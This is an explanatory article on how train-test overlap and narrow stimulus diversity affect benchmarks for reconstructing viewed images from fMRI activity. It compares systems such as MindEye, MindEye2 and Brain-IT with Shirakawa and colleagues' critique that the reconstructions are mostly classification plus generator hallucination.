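# Train-test overlap and limited stimulus diversity in generative-model benchmarks, with examples from brain decoding

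## How image reconstruction from brain activity is trained and tested

Visual image reconstruction is the attempt to turn a person's brain activity into a picture of what that person was looking at. Researchers train a computer system on thousands of brain scans, each paired with the photograph the person was viewing. They then give the system new scans without the photographs and compare its pictures with the originals. Recent systems produce sharp, lifelike images, often with the right animal or vehicle in roughly the right place.

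A reconstructed image can resemble the original even if the system recovered only the picture's general category from the brain scan. Suppose the training pairs include several hundred giraffe photographs, and the system produces a convincing giraffe when tested on a new one. It may have recovered details of that photograph from the scan, such as the angle of the neck and the tree on the left. Or it may have recovered only that the picture showed a giraffe, and an image generator that can already draw giraffes may have supplied the rest. Because many giraffe photographs look alike, the result could still be close to the original. Researchers disagree about how far each explanation accounts for the high scores on the field's most popular dataset. The same uncertainty applies to any generative model whose test items closely resemble its training items.

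### What counts as a new test item

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into a training set, which they use to fit the system, and a test set, which they use only to evaluate it. If they evaluated the system on the training set, it could get a perfect score by memorizing the answers.

The safeguard works only if the test items are new in the way the researchers' claim requires. If the training data included giraffes, an unseen giraffe photograph is a fair test of whether a system can tell giraffes from aeroplanes, but a weak test of whether it can reconstruct anything a person might see. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* that using the same categories in training and testing is fine when the task is to sort items into those categories, but is a flaw when the claim is zero-shot prediction. Zero-shot prediction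 means correctly predicting content, such as an object category, that was absent from the paired brain data used for training.

Researchers have not agreed on how similar training and test images can be. Lahner, Deb and colleagues, who pooled eight collections of brain scans in *MOSAIC*, call the acceptable level partly subjective and dependent on the research question. Some research groups make sure the two sets share no categories, while others only make sure they share no individual pictures.

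"Brain decoding", the general name for predicting mental content from brain activity, covers several tasks. In classification, the system picks an answer from a fixed list of categories. In identification, it picks the image the person saw from a set of candidates, which may all be new to it. In reconstruction, it has to produce the image without a list of options. Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025) write in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* that reconstruction normally implies that a system can predict arbitrary values across the space of possible images, which is far too large to sample during training.

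In an early success, Miyawaki and colleagues (2008) reconstructed images on a 10-by-10 grid of squares, each either on or off. Such a grid allows 2<sup>100</sup> different images, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, so a person could view only a tiny fraction of them in a scanner. The system trained on 440 random patterns and then reconstructed letters and geometric shapes. It could do this because it predicted the contrast of small patches separately and then combined the predictions, so a new image only had to contain patches like those in the training patterns.

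Many studies score image reconstruction with a different task, pairwise identification, which measures how often a prediction is closer to its true target than to one other test item. Chance is 50%. A system can score well on this measure without reproducing much of the image.

### From brain scan to picture

Most work in this field uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes about two millimetres across. The signal is coarse because each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, and slow because blood flow lags behind their activity. In *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*, Shen, Horikawa and colleagues (2019) shifted their recordings by four seconds to allow for this delay. After processing, the response to one photograph is a list of numbers,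 one per voxel, and the visually responsive part of a single brain may supply about 15,000 of them.

Predicting a photograph directly from that list would be very hard. A colour image 256 pixels square has almost 200,000 values, and even the largest datasets have only thousands of training photographs per person. Researchers therefore predict latent features, the numbers a neural network uses to represent an image or text. These often come from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a matching caption similar features. Two photographs of giraffes have similar CLIP features even when hardly any of their pixels match.

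Recent systems use a diffusion model to turn features back into an image. The model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. It can then produce a new picture from noise or a rough draft, guided by text or CLIP features. Diffusion models train on enormous collections of web images, so they can draw a giraffe without any brain data.

Shirakawa and colleagues describe the whole system as a translator, which predicts latent features from brain activity, and a generator, which turns those features into an image. Take one scan through it. A participant looks at a giraffe for three seconds, and a statistical model reduces the recording to a vector **x** with one value per voxel. In the simplest case the translator is a table of weights *W*, and it predicts the features as

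**ŷ** = *W*<sup>⊤</sup>**x**

so that every predicted feature is a weighted sum of voxel values. The weights come from the training pairs. In ridge regression, a standard method, they are the ones that minimise

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

where each row of *X* is a training scan, the same row of *Y* holds the true features of the photograph on view, and λ sets a penalty on large weights that discourages the translator from fitting noise. The generator then receives **ŷ** and draws the picture. In a system of this kind only the translator learns from brain data; the network that defines the features and the generator both come ready-made.

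Two much-discussed systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction (by Takagi and Nishimoto) and Brain-Diffuser (by Ozcelik and VanRullen), follow this plan. In each, the translator predicts two kinds of features. Features that capture layout and colour give a rough first image, which the diffusion model then redraws, guided by the predicted CLIP features. These include text features, which during training are an average over five human captions of the photograph. At test time, the translator has to predict them from the scan alone.

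In the older method of Shen and colleagues, iCNN, the translator predicts how the units of VGG19, an image-recognition network, would respond to the photograph. An algorithm then adjusts an image until VGG19 responds to it in nearly the predicted way. A second network can keep the result looking like a natural photograph, but the method can also run without it.

The translator extracts information from brain activity, and the diffusion model turns that information into an image. The translator might deliver little more than "giraffe, grass, daylight", and the diffusion model would still produce a sharp image of a giraffe on a plain. The sharpness of a reconstruction is therefore almost no evidence of how much the translator extracted, because it comes from the diffusion model.

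### The Natural Scenes Dataset and Deeprecon

Most recent systems train and test on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). According to *Visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (2022), eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs over 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, and participants had to recognise pictures they had already seen. A full course of 10,000 photographs included 1,000 that all participants shared and 9,000 unique to each person, for a total of 73,000 across the eight people.

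The standard split uses the shared photographs for testing and each person's own photographs for training. Many studies use only the four participants who completed every session. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction from Brain* (2026) reports that this leaves 8,859 training and 982 test photographs per person, with up to three scans of each. *Neurons++* (2026), a system for reconstructing both images and video, tests on the 1,000 shared photographs and averages the repeated scans of each to reduce noise.

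All the photographs come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr that Microsoft researchers annotated with captions and labels for 80 categories of object. The *CONFORM NeurIPS Workshop* proposal, a plan for a crowd-sourced fMRI model of vision, lists limited image variety as a weakness of datasets that gather massive amounts of data from a handful of people. In the standard split, no photograph appears in both the training and test sets, but the same categories appear in both, so if a test photograph shows a giraffe, the training set will usually contain many other photographs of giraffes.

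Shen and colleagues built Deeprecon to test reconstruction on object categories absent from the training set. Three people viewed 1,200 training photographs, five times each, in a 3-tesla scanner. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large database of pictures sorted by the object they show. *End-to-End Deep Image Reconstruction From Human Brain Activity* reports that the training photographs cover 150 categories and the 50 test photographs come from 50 others. Participants saw each test photograph 24 times, so averaging the responses gives a much cleaner signal than averaging NSD's three repeats.

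Deeprecon's test set also includes 40 artificial shapes (five shapes in eight colours) and ten black letters, none of which appear in training. These items are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different kind of source than the training items, whereas NSD's shared photographs are in-distribution. Deeprecon is therefore a stricter test of novelty than NSD, but it has only about a seventh as many training photographs. A system may do worse on Deeprecon because the categories are unfamiliar or because it had fewer photographs to train on.

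### Four forms of overlap

Train-test overlap occurs when test items are identical to training items, nearly identical to them, or in the same narrow categories. Large pretrained networks can also introduce overlap, because a test image that is absent from the brain data used for training may still have been used to train CLIP or the generator.

Exact copies, the simplest form of train-test overlap, occur even in carefully assembled datasets. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, compared images' CLIP features and counted two images as identical when their cosine similarity, which is 1 for features pointing in exactly the same direction, reached 0.98. By this measure, 1.58% of ImageNet's validation images, which serve as test items, also occur in its training set. Most of these copies have different labels in the two sets. A standard classifier was right on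 about 80% of the validation images overall but on only 29% of the copies with conflicting labels, presumably because it gave the label it had learned in training. It made no mistakes on the eleven copies whose labels agreed. Memorisation can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. In brain research, copies are a particular risk when researchers merge datasets. Lahner and colleagues had to resolve cases in which the same picture was in one dataset's training set and another's test set.

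Near-duplicates differ only in small ways, such as a crop or a slightly later moment. Ramos and colleagues defined them as images with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.98, and found that 3% of the images in COCO's 2017 validation set have such a match elsewhere in COCO. Often the two images show the same person or object in a different pose. Near-duplicates are a bigger problem in video, since neighbouring frames barely differ. When Shirakawa and colleagues inspected the film clips from a 2011 fMRI study, they found many test frames nearly identical to training frames, probably because adjacent frames had been divided between the training and test sets. Lahner and colleagues used the average similarity between the first and last frames of 1,102 short clips as a threshold, and removed any training image that resembled a test image more closely than that.

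In the giraffe example, the overlap comes from shared categories. Photographs can share a category without matching in detail, so a search for duplicates will not find this overlap. When Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP text features of NSD's photographs, they saw about 40 clusters that could each be described by a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test photographs overlapped considerably. As with classification, whether this is a fault depends on what the researchers claim.

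Overlap between the test images and the data used to pretrain a model's components is the hardest kind to check, because companies seldom publish their training data in full. Shirakawa and colleagues think the web data used to train CLIP and diffusion models probably includes COCO, and Kamitani and colleagues warn that even exposure to similar images could skew results. Ramos and colleagues found exact or near copies of 4.59% of COCO's official test images in LAION, an open web collection of about 400 million pictures. This shows that COCO photographs circulate widely, though the figure does not measure overlap with NSD's own test set.

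The same team tested an open version of CLIP trained on LAION. The model correctly classified 67.7% of the ImageNet images that had a near copy in LAION, and 53.5% of those that had none. Some of that gap may arise because photographs that people copy often are easier to recognise. Nobody has used this kind of comparison to show how much exposure to near copies adds to a score in brain decoding, where the translator must still extract the features from a noisy scan.

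Deeprecon only partly avoids train-test overlap. The iCNN method relies on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet, which is also the source of Deeprecon's photographs. A test category left out of the translator's training data may therefore still have been in the training data of VGG19, whose features the translator predicts. The artificial shapes are a cleaner test because Shen and colleagues' translator and VGG19 were both trained only on natural images. Shirakawa and colleagues recommend a stricter test, using pictures that have never been on the public internet.

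### Why a large dataset can still be too narrow

Stimulus diversity is how much of the space of possible images a set covers, as distinct from how many images it contains. Limited diversity and train-test overlap can occur separately, because diversity is a property of one set and overlap is a relation between two. For example, if a translator were trained on brain responses to 10,000 images of giraffes and tested on images of kitchens, there would be no overlap, and the translator would fail because its training data contained no examples of how brain activity relates to kitchens. Removing overlap reveals a lack of diversity without correcting it.

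The number of scans can overstate how diverse the stimuli are. An NSD participant who completed every session has 30,000 scans, but these cover only 10,000 photographs, each viewed three times. The repeats reduce noise without adding content, and more photographs of tennis matches would add little. The number of categories is also only a rough guide to diversity, because a single COCO scene may contain several kinds of object, while each of Deeprecon's 150 training categories has only eight photographs.

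In a simulation, Shirakawa and colleagues generated artificial brain data and features that fell into clusters, kept the amount of training data large and fixed, and varied only the number of clusters. With few clusters, the translator never placed an item from a new cluster correctly, but with many, it did as well on new clusters as on familiar ones.

Lahner and colleagues found a similar pattern in real scans. For each of 93 people, they picked 200 pictures that closely resembled one another and 200 that differed as much as possible, then trained a simple linear translator on each set. They repeated this fifty times with different starting pictures. The varied sets gave more accurate and consistent predictions on held-out photographs and other images, although the size of the benefit differed considerably between people and datasets. The translators predicted features of the pictures, so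 the experiment tested only that stage, not finished reconstructions.

In a 2025 talk at the neuroscience conference CCN, in the session *Visual Processing in Brains and Models I*, Johannes Roth and Martin Hebart used 120 million natural photographs from the web as a stand-in for human visual experience. They found that existing brain datasets covered only a restricted part of that range, and that the gaps impaired predictions for unfamiliar kinds of images. The photographs people post online are an imperfect sample of what they see, so the true gaps may be larger or lie elsewhere. Roth and Hebart also found that moderately sized datasets can generalise well if their images come from a diverse enough pool.

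The best way to choose training images depends on the test. When Lahner and colleagues drew training sets of different sizes from NSD, random selection gave the best results on natural photographs. Choosing the most dissimilar pictures helped with artificial images, but only for sets of up to about half of the available photographs. Below that size, models trained on the more varied sets often predicted the artificial images better than models trained on all the photographs.

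## The case that high scores show real decoding

Systems trained on NSD can often tell which of nearly a thousand photographs a person saw, even when a dozen of the candidates show the same animal. A system that recovered only the category of each photograph could not do this. Reconstructions have also improved steadily since 2023 on an almost unchanged test, and they now match the originals better in layout and colour, which a category label does not specify.

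### From Takagi and Nishimoto to MindEye2

In 2023, Takagi and Nishimoto showed that a simple method, ridge regression, could control a large image generator using brain activity. They used different sets of voxels to predict a rough draft of the image and the text features that guide Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. Later that year, Brain-Diffuser also used ridge regression, but it took its draft from a network that compresses images at several levels of detail, and its generator, Versatile Diffusion, accepts image features as well as text features.

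*Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes MindEye, which uses a much larger translator. It replaces ridge regression with a neural network of 940 million parameters, trained separately for each of four participants on 24,980 scans apiece. The network feeds a retrieval module, which learns to match each scan to the right photograph, and a "diffusion prior", which converts the network's output into CLIP features that an image generator can use. Separating the modules matters because the two jobs conflict. When the team trained a single output to do both, it found the right photograph only 13.3% of the time for one participant, compared with 97.2% with two modules.

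MindEye also predicts a blurry draft that captures colour and position. It then generates 16 pictures from each scan and, without using the original photograph, keeps the one whose CLIP features are closest to those it predicted from the brain.

*MindEye2* (Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues, 2024) uses ridge regression to map each person's 13,000 to 18,000 voxels to a shared space of 4,096 values, and every later step is the same for all participants. The team trained the system on seven people and could then adapt it to an eighth with one session of 750 image presentations, about an hour of scanning.

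MindEye2 also retrained a newer version of Stable Diffusion to reconstruct a picture as closely as possible from its CLIP features. Given the true features of a photograph, the retrained generator produced a nearly identical image. The generator can therefore reproduce detail if the translator supplies it, and most of the remaining error must come from the translator. MindEye2 keeps the first picture it generates instead of choosing among several.

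### Finding the right zebra

MindEye's retrieval test identifies the photograph a participant saw without using an image generator. The system predicts image features from a brain scan, compares them with the true features of every candidate photograph, and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity. For the first participant, it picked the right photograph out of all 982 test images 93.2% of the time. Many of the candidates looked alike, including more than a dozen photographs of zebras.

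Scotti and colleagues use the zebras to explain why this is evidence of detail finer than category. If the features predicted from a scan showed only that the person saw a zebra, the system would have to guess which zebra. Simple arithmetic shows how badly such guessing would do. Suppose the test set has *N* images in *K* groups, with *n*<sub>k</sub> images in group *k*, and a system always identifies the right group but then guesses within it. Its expected accuracy is

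Σ<sub>k</sub> (*n*<sub>k</sub>/*N*) × (1/*n*<sub>k</sub>) = *K*/*N*

whatever the sizes of the groups. With the roughly 40 clusters that Shirakawa and colleagues saw in NSD's photographs, the system would be right about 4% of the time. With one group for each of COCO's 80 object labels, it would be right about 8% of the time. To reach 93.2%, it would have to sort the 982 images into about 915 groups, most of them containing a single photograph.

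The retrieval module learns such distinctions because its training rewards them. In simplified form, it minimises

−log [ exp(**p**<sub>i</sub>·**t**<sub>i</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(**p**<sub>i</sub>·**t**<sub>m</sub>/τ) ]

where **p**<sub>i</sub> is the prediction from scan *i*, **t**<sub>i</sub> holds the true features of the photograph on view, the sum runs over all the photographs in a training batch, and τ sets how heavily near misses count. The value is small only if the prediction is much closer to its own photograph than to the others. When a batch contains two zebras, the network has to find something in the scans that tells them apart.

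For comparison with earlier work, the team also ran a test with 300 candidates, where chance is 0.3%. Averaged over four participants, MindEye found the right photograph 93.6% of the time, compared with 21.1% for Brain-Diffuser. Both systems used the same scan dataset and test images, so Brain-Diffuser scored lower because of its translator, not because the brain data lacked information. Scotti and colleagues later reported 98.3% for MindEye2, and 84.1% for the original MindEye on an enlarged release of NSD.

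Another experiment suggests that the information concerns particular parts of a picture. CLIP can represent a photograph with one set of features for the whole image or with 257 sets, most of which relate to small patches. A version of MindEye that predicted all 257 sets found the right photograph 89.6% of the time, compared with 61.1% for a version that predicted only the whole-image features. But the second version had a seventh as many parameters, so the patches may not explain the entire difference.

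MindEye's predicted features could also be used to search LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images. For each scan, the system retrieved 16 candidates and kept the one closest to its prediction, with extra code to prevent it from returning the original photograph. The retrieved images often resembled what the person had seen, and they scored 86.1% on pairwise identification with CLIP features, compared with 94.1% for MindEye's generated pictures. This shows that the predicted features are specific enough to be useful for searching billions of images, although a retrieved photograph supplies its own realistic detail, as a generator would.

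The retrieval results rule out the simplest version of the classification account, in which the translator recovers one label per photograph, but they are consistent with a subtler version. About ten yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 982 images if each answer halves the remaining candidates. A translator might therefore identify a photograph from a combination of attributes that each appeared many times in training, such as two animals, dry grass and a bright sky. This would be more than classification into 40 categories, but it would not show that the translator could handle an attribute absent from its training data.

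Retrieval is also easier than reconstruction, because the right answer is already among the candidates. In MindEye2, the module that scores 98.3% on retrieval isn't used to generate the reconstructed images, so researchers have to test those images directly to show that they contain image-specific detail.

### Brain-IT and the current scores

The table gives scores on NSD's shared photographs, averaged over the four participants who completed every session. Pixel correlation and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, compare the reconstruction directly with the original, and 1 is a perfect match. The last two columns give pairwise identification scores based on features from two networks, Inception and CLIP.

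| System | Year | Pixel correlation | SSIM | Inception | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 2023 | 0.246 | 0.410 | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 2023 | 0.273 | 0.365 | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| MindEye | 2023 | 0.319 | 0.360 | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| NeuroVLA | 2024 | 0.265 | 0.357 | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| MindEye2 | 2024 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 95.4% | 93.0% |
| MindTuner | 2025 | 0.322 | 0.421 | 95.6% | 93.8% |
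| MindHier | 2025 | 0.326 | 0.461 | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Brain-IT | 2025 | 0.386 | 0.486 | 97.3% | 96.4% |

The MindHier figures come from *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the diffusion model with a generator that draws a small, coarse picture first and then adds detail at larger sizes. A version without the extra layout features reached 96.4% on the CLIP measure, but its pixel correlation fell to 0.235. The other figures come from *Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025), which took most of the competing methods' scores from earlier publications. The conditions differ slightly, since some teams trained on 37 sessions instead of 40, or tested on 982 images instead of 1,000.

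Brain-IT, developed at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, has the best score in three of the four columns. It sorts each person's roughly 40,000 voxels into 128 groups according to how they respond to images, and uses the same groups for everyone. A transformer, a type of network that learns how its inputs relate to one another, combines information across the groups. For individual patches of the picture, it then predicts CLIP features for the content and features from a VGG network for the layout. As in iCNN, Brain-IT then searches for a picture whose VGG features nearly match the predicted ones, here by adjusting a small untrained network. A diffusion model refines this rough picture.

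Brain-IT makes its rough pictures without a diffusion model, yet they score 95.9% with Inception features and 85.8% with CLIP features, and their pixel correlation of 0.438 is higher than that of the finished pictures. Most of Brain-IT's performance on these measures therefore does not depend on a generator that can invent a convincing scene. The translator could still be blending layouts it learned from similar training photographs.

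Beliy and colleagues agree with part of the criticism of earlier systems. They write that leading methods produce pleasing images that often don't match the original, and they blame diffusion models that can make realistic images with little guidance from brain activity. They also warn that pairwise scores make the problem look closer to solved than it is, because each comparison includes only one wrong answer.

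In a harder test, they measured how often CLIP features could match a finished reconstruction to its original among 1,000 photographs. For the first participant, the match was correct for 39.3% of Brain-IT's reconstructions and 23.8% of MindEye2's. By the same arithmetic as before, the rate would be about 4% if the pictures conveyed only one of 40 categories, and about 8% if they conveyed only one of 80. The finished pictures therefore contain information beyond a single category. They also appear to lose much of what the translator can extract, since MindEye2's retrieval module was right 98.3% of the time, although the two tests are not identical.

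Brain-IT needs little data from a new person. After training on other people, it adapts only the values that describe the new person's voxels. With one hour of scans, it reaches 93.0% on the CLIP measure, the same as MindEye2 with 40 hours. This is real generalisation to new people, but not to new kinds of images, because the new person looks at photographs from the same collection.

The team also trained Brain-IT on about 120,000 extra photographs that nobody had viewed in the scanner, using a second model to predict the brain response to each. These photographs also come from COCO, so they add more training images but no new source. Training without them changed the results only modestly, to a CLIP score of 95.2% and a pixel correlation of 0.365.

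### Why researchers test on familiar kinds of images

In most machine learning, the test set is sampled from the same source as the training set, so a high score supports the prediction that the system will do about as well on new items from that source. NSD's standard split works this way, so its scores estimate how well a system would reconstruct another COCO photograph seen by one of the same participants. These estimates are valid as long as nobody has tuned the system on the test images. The MindEye team developed its system on training and validation data from one participant and left the test set alone until it trained the final models.

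Scotti and colleagues also wrote that MindEye works only for natural scenes like those in COCO, and that other kinds of images would need more brain data and specialised generators. On this reading, a failure on artificial shapes would not contradict the paper, which never claimed that MindEye could reconstruct them.

A related argument is that people normally see natural scenes, with people, animals and furniture in cluttered surroundings, and seldom see a single coloured square on a blank background. A system that worked only on natural scenes would still cover much of visual experience. How much depends on how well COCO represents what people see, and Roth and Hebart found gaps in the coverage of existing brain datasets.

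The common split also lets researchers measure progress. Because research groups test on the same photographs, Brain-IT's advantage over Takagi and Nishimoto's system cannot come from an easier test. Beliy and colleagues could even compute new measures on pictures that rival teams had already generated. However, a shared test does not show why the better system scores higher. It may recover more detail from the scan, or it may make better use of the resemblance between training and test photographs.

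NSD's designers had a broader purpose than reconstruction. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) describes the dataset as an effort to link neuroscience and artificial intelligence by extensively sampling brain responses related to vision and memory. Showing many photographs to a few people suits that purpose. The shared photographs let researchers compare brains, and reconstruction researchers later adopted them as a convenient test set. If the split is a poor test of zero-shot prediction, researchers who use it to claim zero-shot prediction are responsible for that misuse, rather than the dataset being flawed.

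Finally, recovering the general content of what someone sees could be useful even if the details are wrong. Scotti and colleagues suggest that reconstruction might help patients who are conscious but cannot move or speak, or reveal that people with depression perceive the negative parts of a scene as more prominent. A patient who wants water needs a system that can recover "water", not the shape of the glass. This argument would hold even if the critics were right about classification, so it supports the technology's value but not the claim that it reconstructs images.

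The builders of these systems have mostly left such arguments implicit and treated the split as standard practice. The Brain-IT paper appeared the year after Shirakawa and colleagues published their critique and does not cite it. *Neurons++*, from October 2026, comes closer to an answer by acknowledging that a plausible picture may owe more to the generator than to the brain, and by testing for this directly. When its developers changed the brain data in small steps, the output changed in the expected direction, and it also responded when they removed or amplified signals from particular brain regions. These tests show that the output depends on brain activity, but they do not settle the dispute, because the output of a system that merely classified the image would also depend on brain activity.

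### Claims that go beyond the test

The evidence indicates that when a participant looks at a new photograph similar to those in COCO, current systems can recover much of its content and some of its layout, and do so better than the systems of 2023. The scans also contain enough detail to distinguish many photographs with the same subject matter. Scores on the standard split cannot show how a system would perform on an arbitrary image, a mental image or a dream.

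Scotti and colleagues nevertheless wrote that it should be possible to extend existing models from perception to mental imagery without training new ones. Beliy and colleagues, whose experiments all use NSD, described their task as reconstructing "images seen by people", with no restriction to familiar kinds of photograph. They listed the study of imagery and dreams among its possible uses.

Press coverage in autumn 2026, after the Weizmann Institute publicised Brain-IT, often led with the larger claims. The institute itself called the system a "mind-reading" model, according to Jeffay's *AI system that can 'read your mind' developed in Israel* (2026), which adds that nobody has shown Brain-IT reconstructing dreams or arbitrary thoughts. The pictures the article describes include a surfer, a giraffe, a banana and a game of frisbee, all subjects that COCO labels. Mathrubhumi, an Indian outlet,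 went further with the headline *Israeli Scientists Develop 'Brain-IT' AI System to Reconstruct Images from Thoughts* (2026), although the participants were looking at photographs. In November, Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity* credited the system with "eerie accuracy".

Other coverage was more careful. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *חוקרי ויצמן משחזרים תמונות מפעילות מוחית*, a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan, wrote that the results do not demonstrate an ability to read free thoughts, intentions or dreams. Blizovsky also explained that the one hour of scanning is enough to adapt a trained system to another brain, but not to build one from scratch.

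The Chinese financial news service Cailianshe asked in a headline whether dream reading would come next. Its article, *AI"读心"新突破* (2026), quotes Michal Irani, who leads the Brain-IT team, as saying that reading dreams might one day be possible if researchers can overcome the obstacles. The obstacle Irani describes is speed, because the images in a video or a dream change dozens of times a second, while an fMRI scan takes about two seconds. Even with a faster scanner, decoding would still be difficult because a dream may contain scenes unlike any of the training photographs.

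## The case that high scores mostly show classification

Shirakawa and colleagues think that a realistic reconstruction from an NSD scan is good mostly because the translator identifies the photograph's familiar category and the diffusion model then invents a convincing picture of that category. They call the invented part hallucination, the usual word for plausible but wrong AI output. If a reconstruction shows a giraffe beside a tree, as in the original photograph, that may only be because people often photograph giraffes near trees.

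Shirakawa and colleagues first presented this argument on a conference poster in May 2024. They released the full paper the same month, and the journal *Neural Networks* published it in 2025. The translators they examined output a list of features, like any regression model, rather than a label, so "classification" is not meant literally. The team claims that these features stay close to those of the training categories whatever the person is looking at, and calls this effect output dimension collapse.

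Shirakawa and colleagues make a stronger claim in their introduction than in their abstract. In the abstract, they write that recent reconstructions "may primarily be" a blend of classification and hallucination. In the introduction, they conclude that the reconstructions are "essentially" the result of the two. A system could recover some layout and colour as well as the category under the weaker claim, but the stronger one leaves little room for either layout or colour.

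### What the critics expect of a decoder

The critics accept that reconstructing new images may be possible. They judge newer systems against decoders from their own field that handled content absent from the training data. In 2009, for instance, Brouwer and Heeger scanned people looking at colours and identified colours left out of the training set. The method worked because the training colours covered most of the range of possible colours, so a new one always lay among familiar ones.

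Photographs vary in far more ways than colours do, so no experiment could cover them as thoroughly. Shirakawa and colleagues' solution is a compositional representation, which describes each new item as a new combination of parts the system has already learned. The grids of small patches that Miyawaki and colleagues used are a simple case. Kamitani and colleagues write that developers of recent generative systems often overlook this compositional ability. They add that some early reconstruction studies, which predate diffusion models, did not test it critically either.

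A caption such as "a giraffe standing in a field" fits many different pictures. Even if a translator predicted the caption's features perfectly, the generator would still have to fill in where the giraffe stands and which way it faces. Shirakawa and colleagues therefore argue that text features alone can never be enough to reconstruct an image. The systems they tested also predict features for layout and colour, so this objection applies to only part of each system.

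### The same methods on two datasets

The argument began when Shirakawa and colleagues tried to repeat published results on different data. They chose StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, which they call text-guided methods because both predict features of captions. For comparison, they ran the older iCNN method, which uses no captions. They trained and tested all three on NSD and then on Deeprecon, whose test categories don't appear in its training set.

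Deeprecon had no captions, which the text-guided methods need. The team paid online workers to write five captions for each training photograph, the same number the methods use with NSD.

On NSD, the published results mostly held up. Brain-Diffuser's pictures reproduced most of the layout and subject matter of the test photographs. StableDiffusionReconstruction did slightly worse than in its original publication, but its pictures still usually showed the right subject. The iCNN pictures looked less like photographs but showed the main structure of the objects.

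On Deeprecon, the text-guided methods still produced pictures that looked like photographs, but they matched the originals much less closely. The most striking failures were on the artificial shapes. When a participant had looked at a plain coloured shape, these methods produced a realistic photographic image that looked little like it. The iCNN method gave recognisable reconstructions of both the photographs and the shapes.

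The evidence from this comparison is narrow relative to its influence. The team used only one participant from each dataset, so the comparison cannot show how much the results vary between people. The team also relied largely on visual comparison, printing example reconstructions beside the originals and describing the difference without quantifying the drop.

They relied on visual inspection because they think the field's usual pairwise scores can be high even when a picture conveys little beyond its category. They consider inspection across varied test images the most important first step in judging a reconstruction, with numerical measures to follow. Inspection is probably enough for the shapes, since a street scene is easy to tell from a red square. The outputs for the photographs are poorer but not absurd, so a reader has to trust that the printed examples are typical.

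### Why realism stopped being evidence of accuracy

A viewer who sees a sharp, lifelike reconstruction tends to assume that it is accurate. Shirakawa and colleagues offer an explanation, which they describe as speculation, of why this used to be a sensible assumption and no longer is. Let *T* be the event that a reconstruction truthfully shows what the person saw, and *R* the event that it looks realistic. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a realistic picture is truthful:

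Pr(*T* | *R*) = Pr(*R* | *T*) × Pr(*T*) / Pr(*R*)

Before diffusion models, realistic output was rare, so Pr(*R*) was small. People also expected an accurate reconstruction of a natural scene to look natural, which made Pr(*R* | *T*) close to 1. Dividing by the small Pr(*R*) therefore made Pr(*T* | *R*) large, unless accurate reconstructions were themselves extremely rare.

Suppose an older system makes 100 reconstructions, of which 10 are accurate. All 10 accurate ones look realistic, and so do 2 of the 90 inaccurate ones. Of the 12 realistic pictures, 10 are accurate, or 83%. If the same system is then given a diffusion model that makes every picture look realistic without improving what the translator extracts, only 10 of the 100 realistic pictures are accurate, or 10%.

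The chance that a realistic picture is accurate can fall even if the system improves. If a better translator raised the number of accurate pictures from 10 to 40, that chance would be 40%, still less than half what it was before. When every output looks realistic, Pr(*R*) is 1 and the formula reduces to Pr(*T*). The viewer then learns nothing from the realism and can judge the system's accuracy only from other evidence.

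The results for the Deeprecon shapes support the main assumption in this argument, that generators now make even inaccurate pictures look realistic. An accurate reconstruction of a coloured square on a blank background would not look like a photograph, so every photographic picture that the text-guided methods produced for a shape was realistic but wrong.

The argument is framed as if a reconstruction were either accurate or inaccurate, but reconstructions are usually right about some things and wrong about others. A picture may show the right animal in the right place with the wrong background. The same reasoning still applies to each detail, because a diffusion model draws an invented tree as sharply as one that the translator recovered. Nor is the argument evidence that any particular reconstruction is inaccurate. It rules out one kind of evidence for accuracy, but direct comparisons with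 the original still count, including the pixel correlations and retrieval tests that the builders of newer systems report.

### What the comparison can and cannot isolate

The drop on Deeprecon doesn't isolate the effect of overlap between training and test categories, because the two datasets also differ in scanner strength, the source of the photographs, the amount of data and the groups of workers who supplied the captions. The Deeprecon participant supplied about 8,000 scans, compared with about 30,000 for the NSD participant.

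The smaller training set is the most serious rival explanation. Both text-guided methods use ridge regression, whose predictions tend to move toward the average of the training data when there are too few examples. A diffusion model given such generic features would still produce a sharp, realistic image. Its content would be wrong, much like what the team saw, even if the test categories had been familiar.

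The iCNN results help to rule out some of these explanations. iCNN produced recognisable pictures from the same Deeprecon scans of the same person, so the scans were not too few or too noisy for reconstruction. Noise in the test scans is also an unlikely cause because Deeprecon averages many more viewings of each test photograph than NSD does.

But iCNN is an imperfect control because it predicts a different set of features, which may be easier to learn from 1,200 photographs than CLIP features are. It also comes from the critics' own laboratory. Yukiyasu Kamitani, the senior researcher on the critique, co-wrote the 2019 study that introduced both iCNN and Deeprecon, so the method could have been tuned to that dataset. This is less likely given that iCNN also did well on NSD, which appeared three years after iCNN was published.

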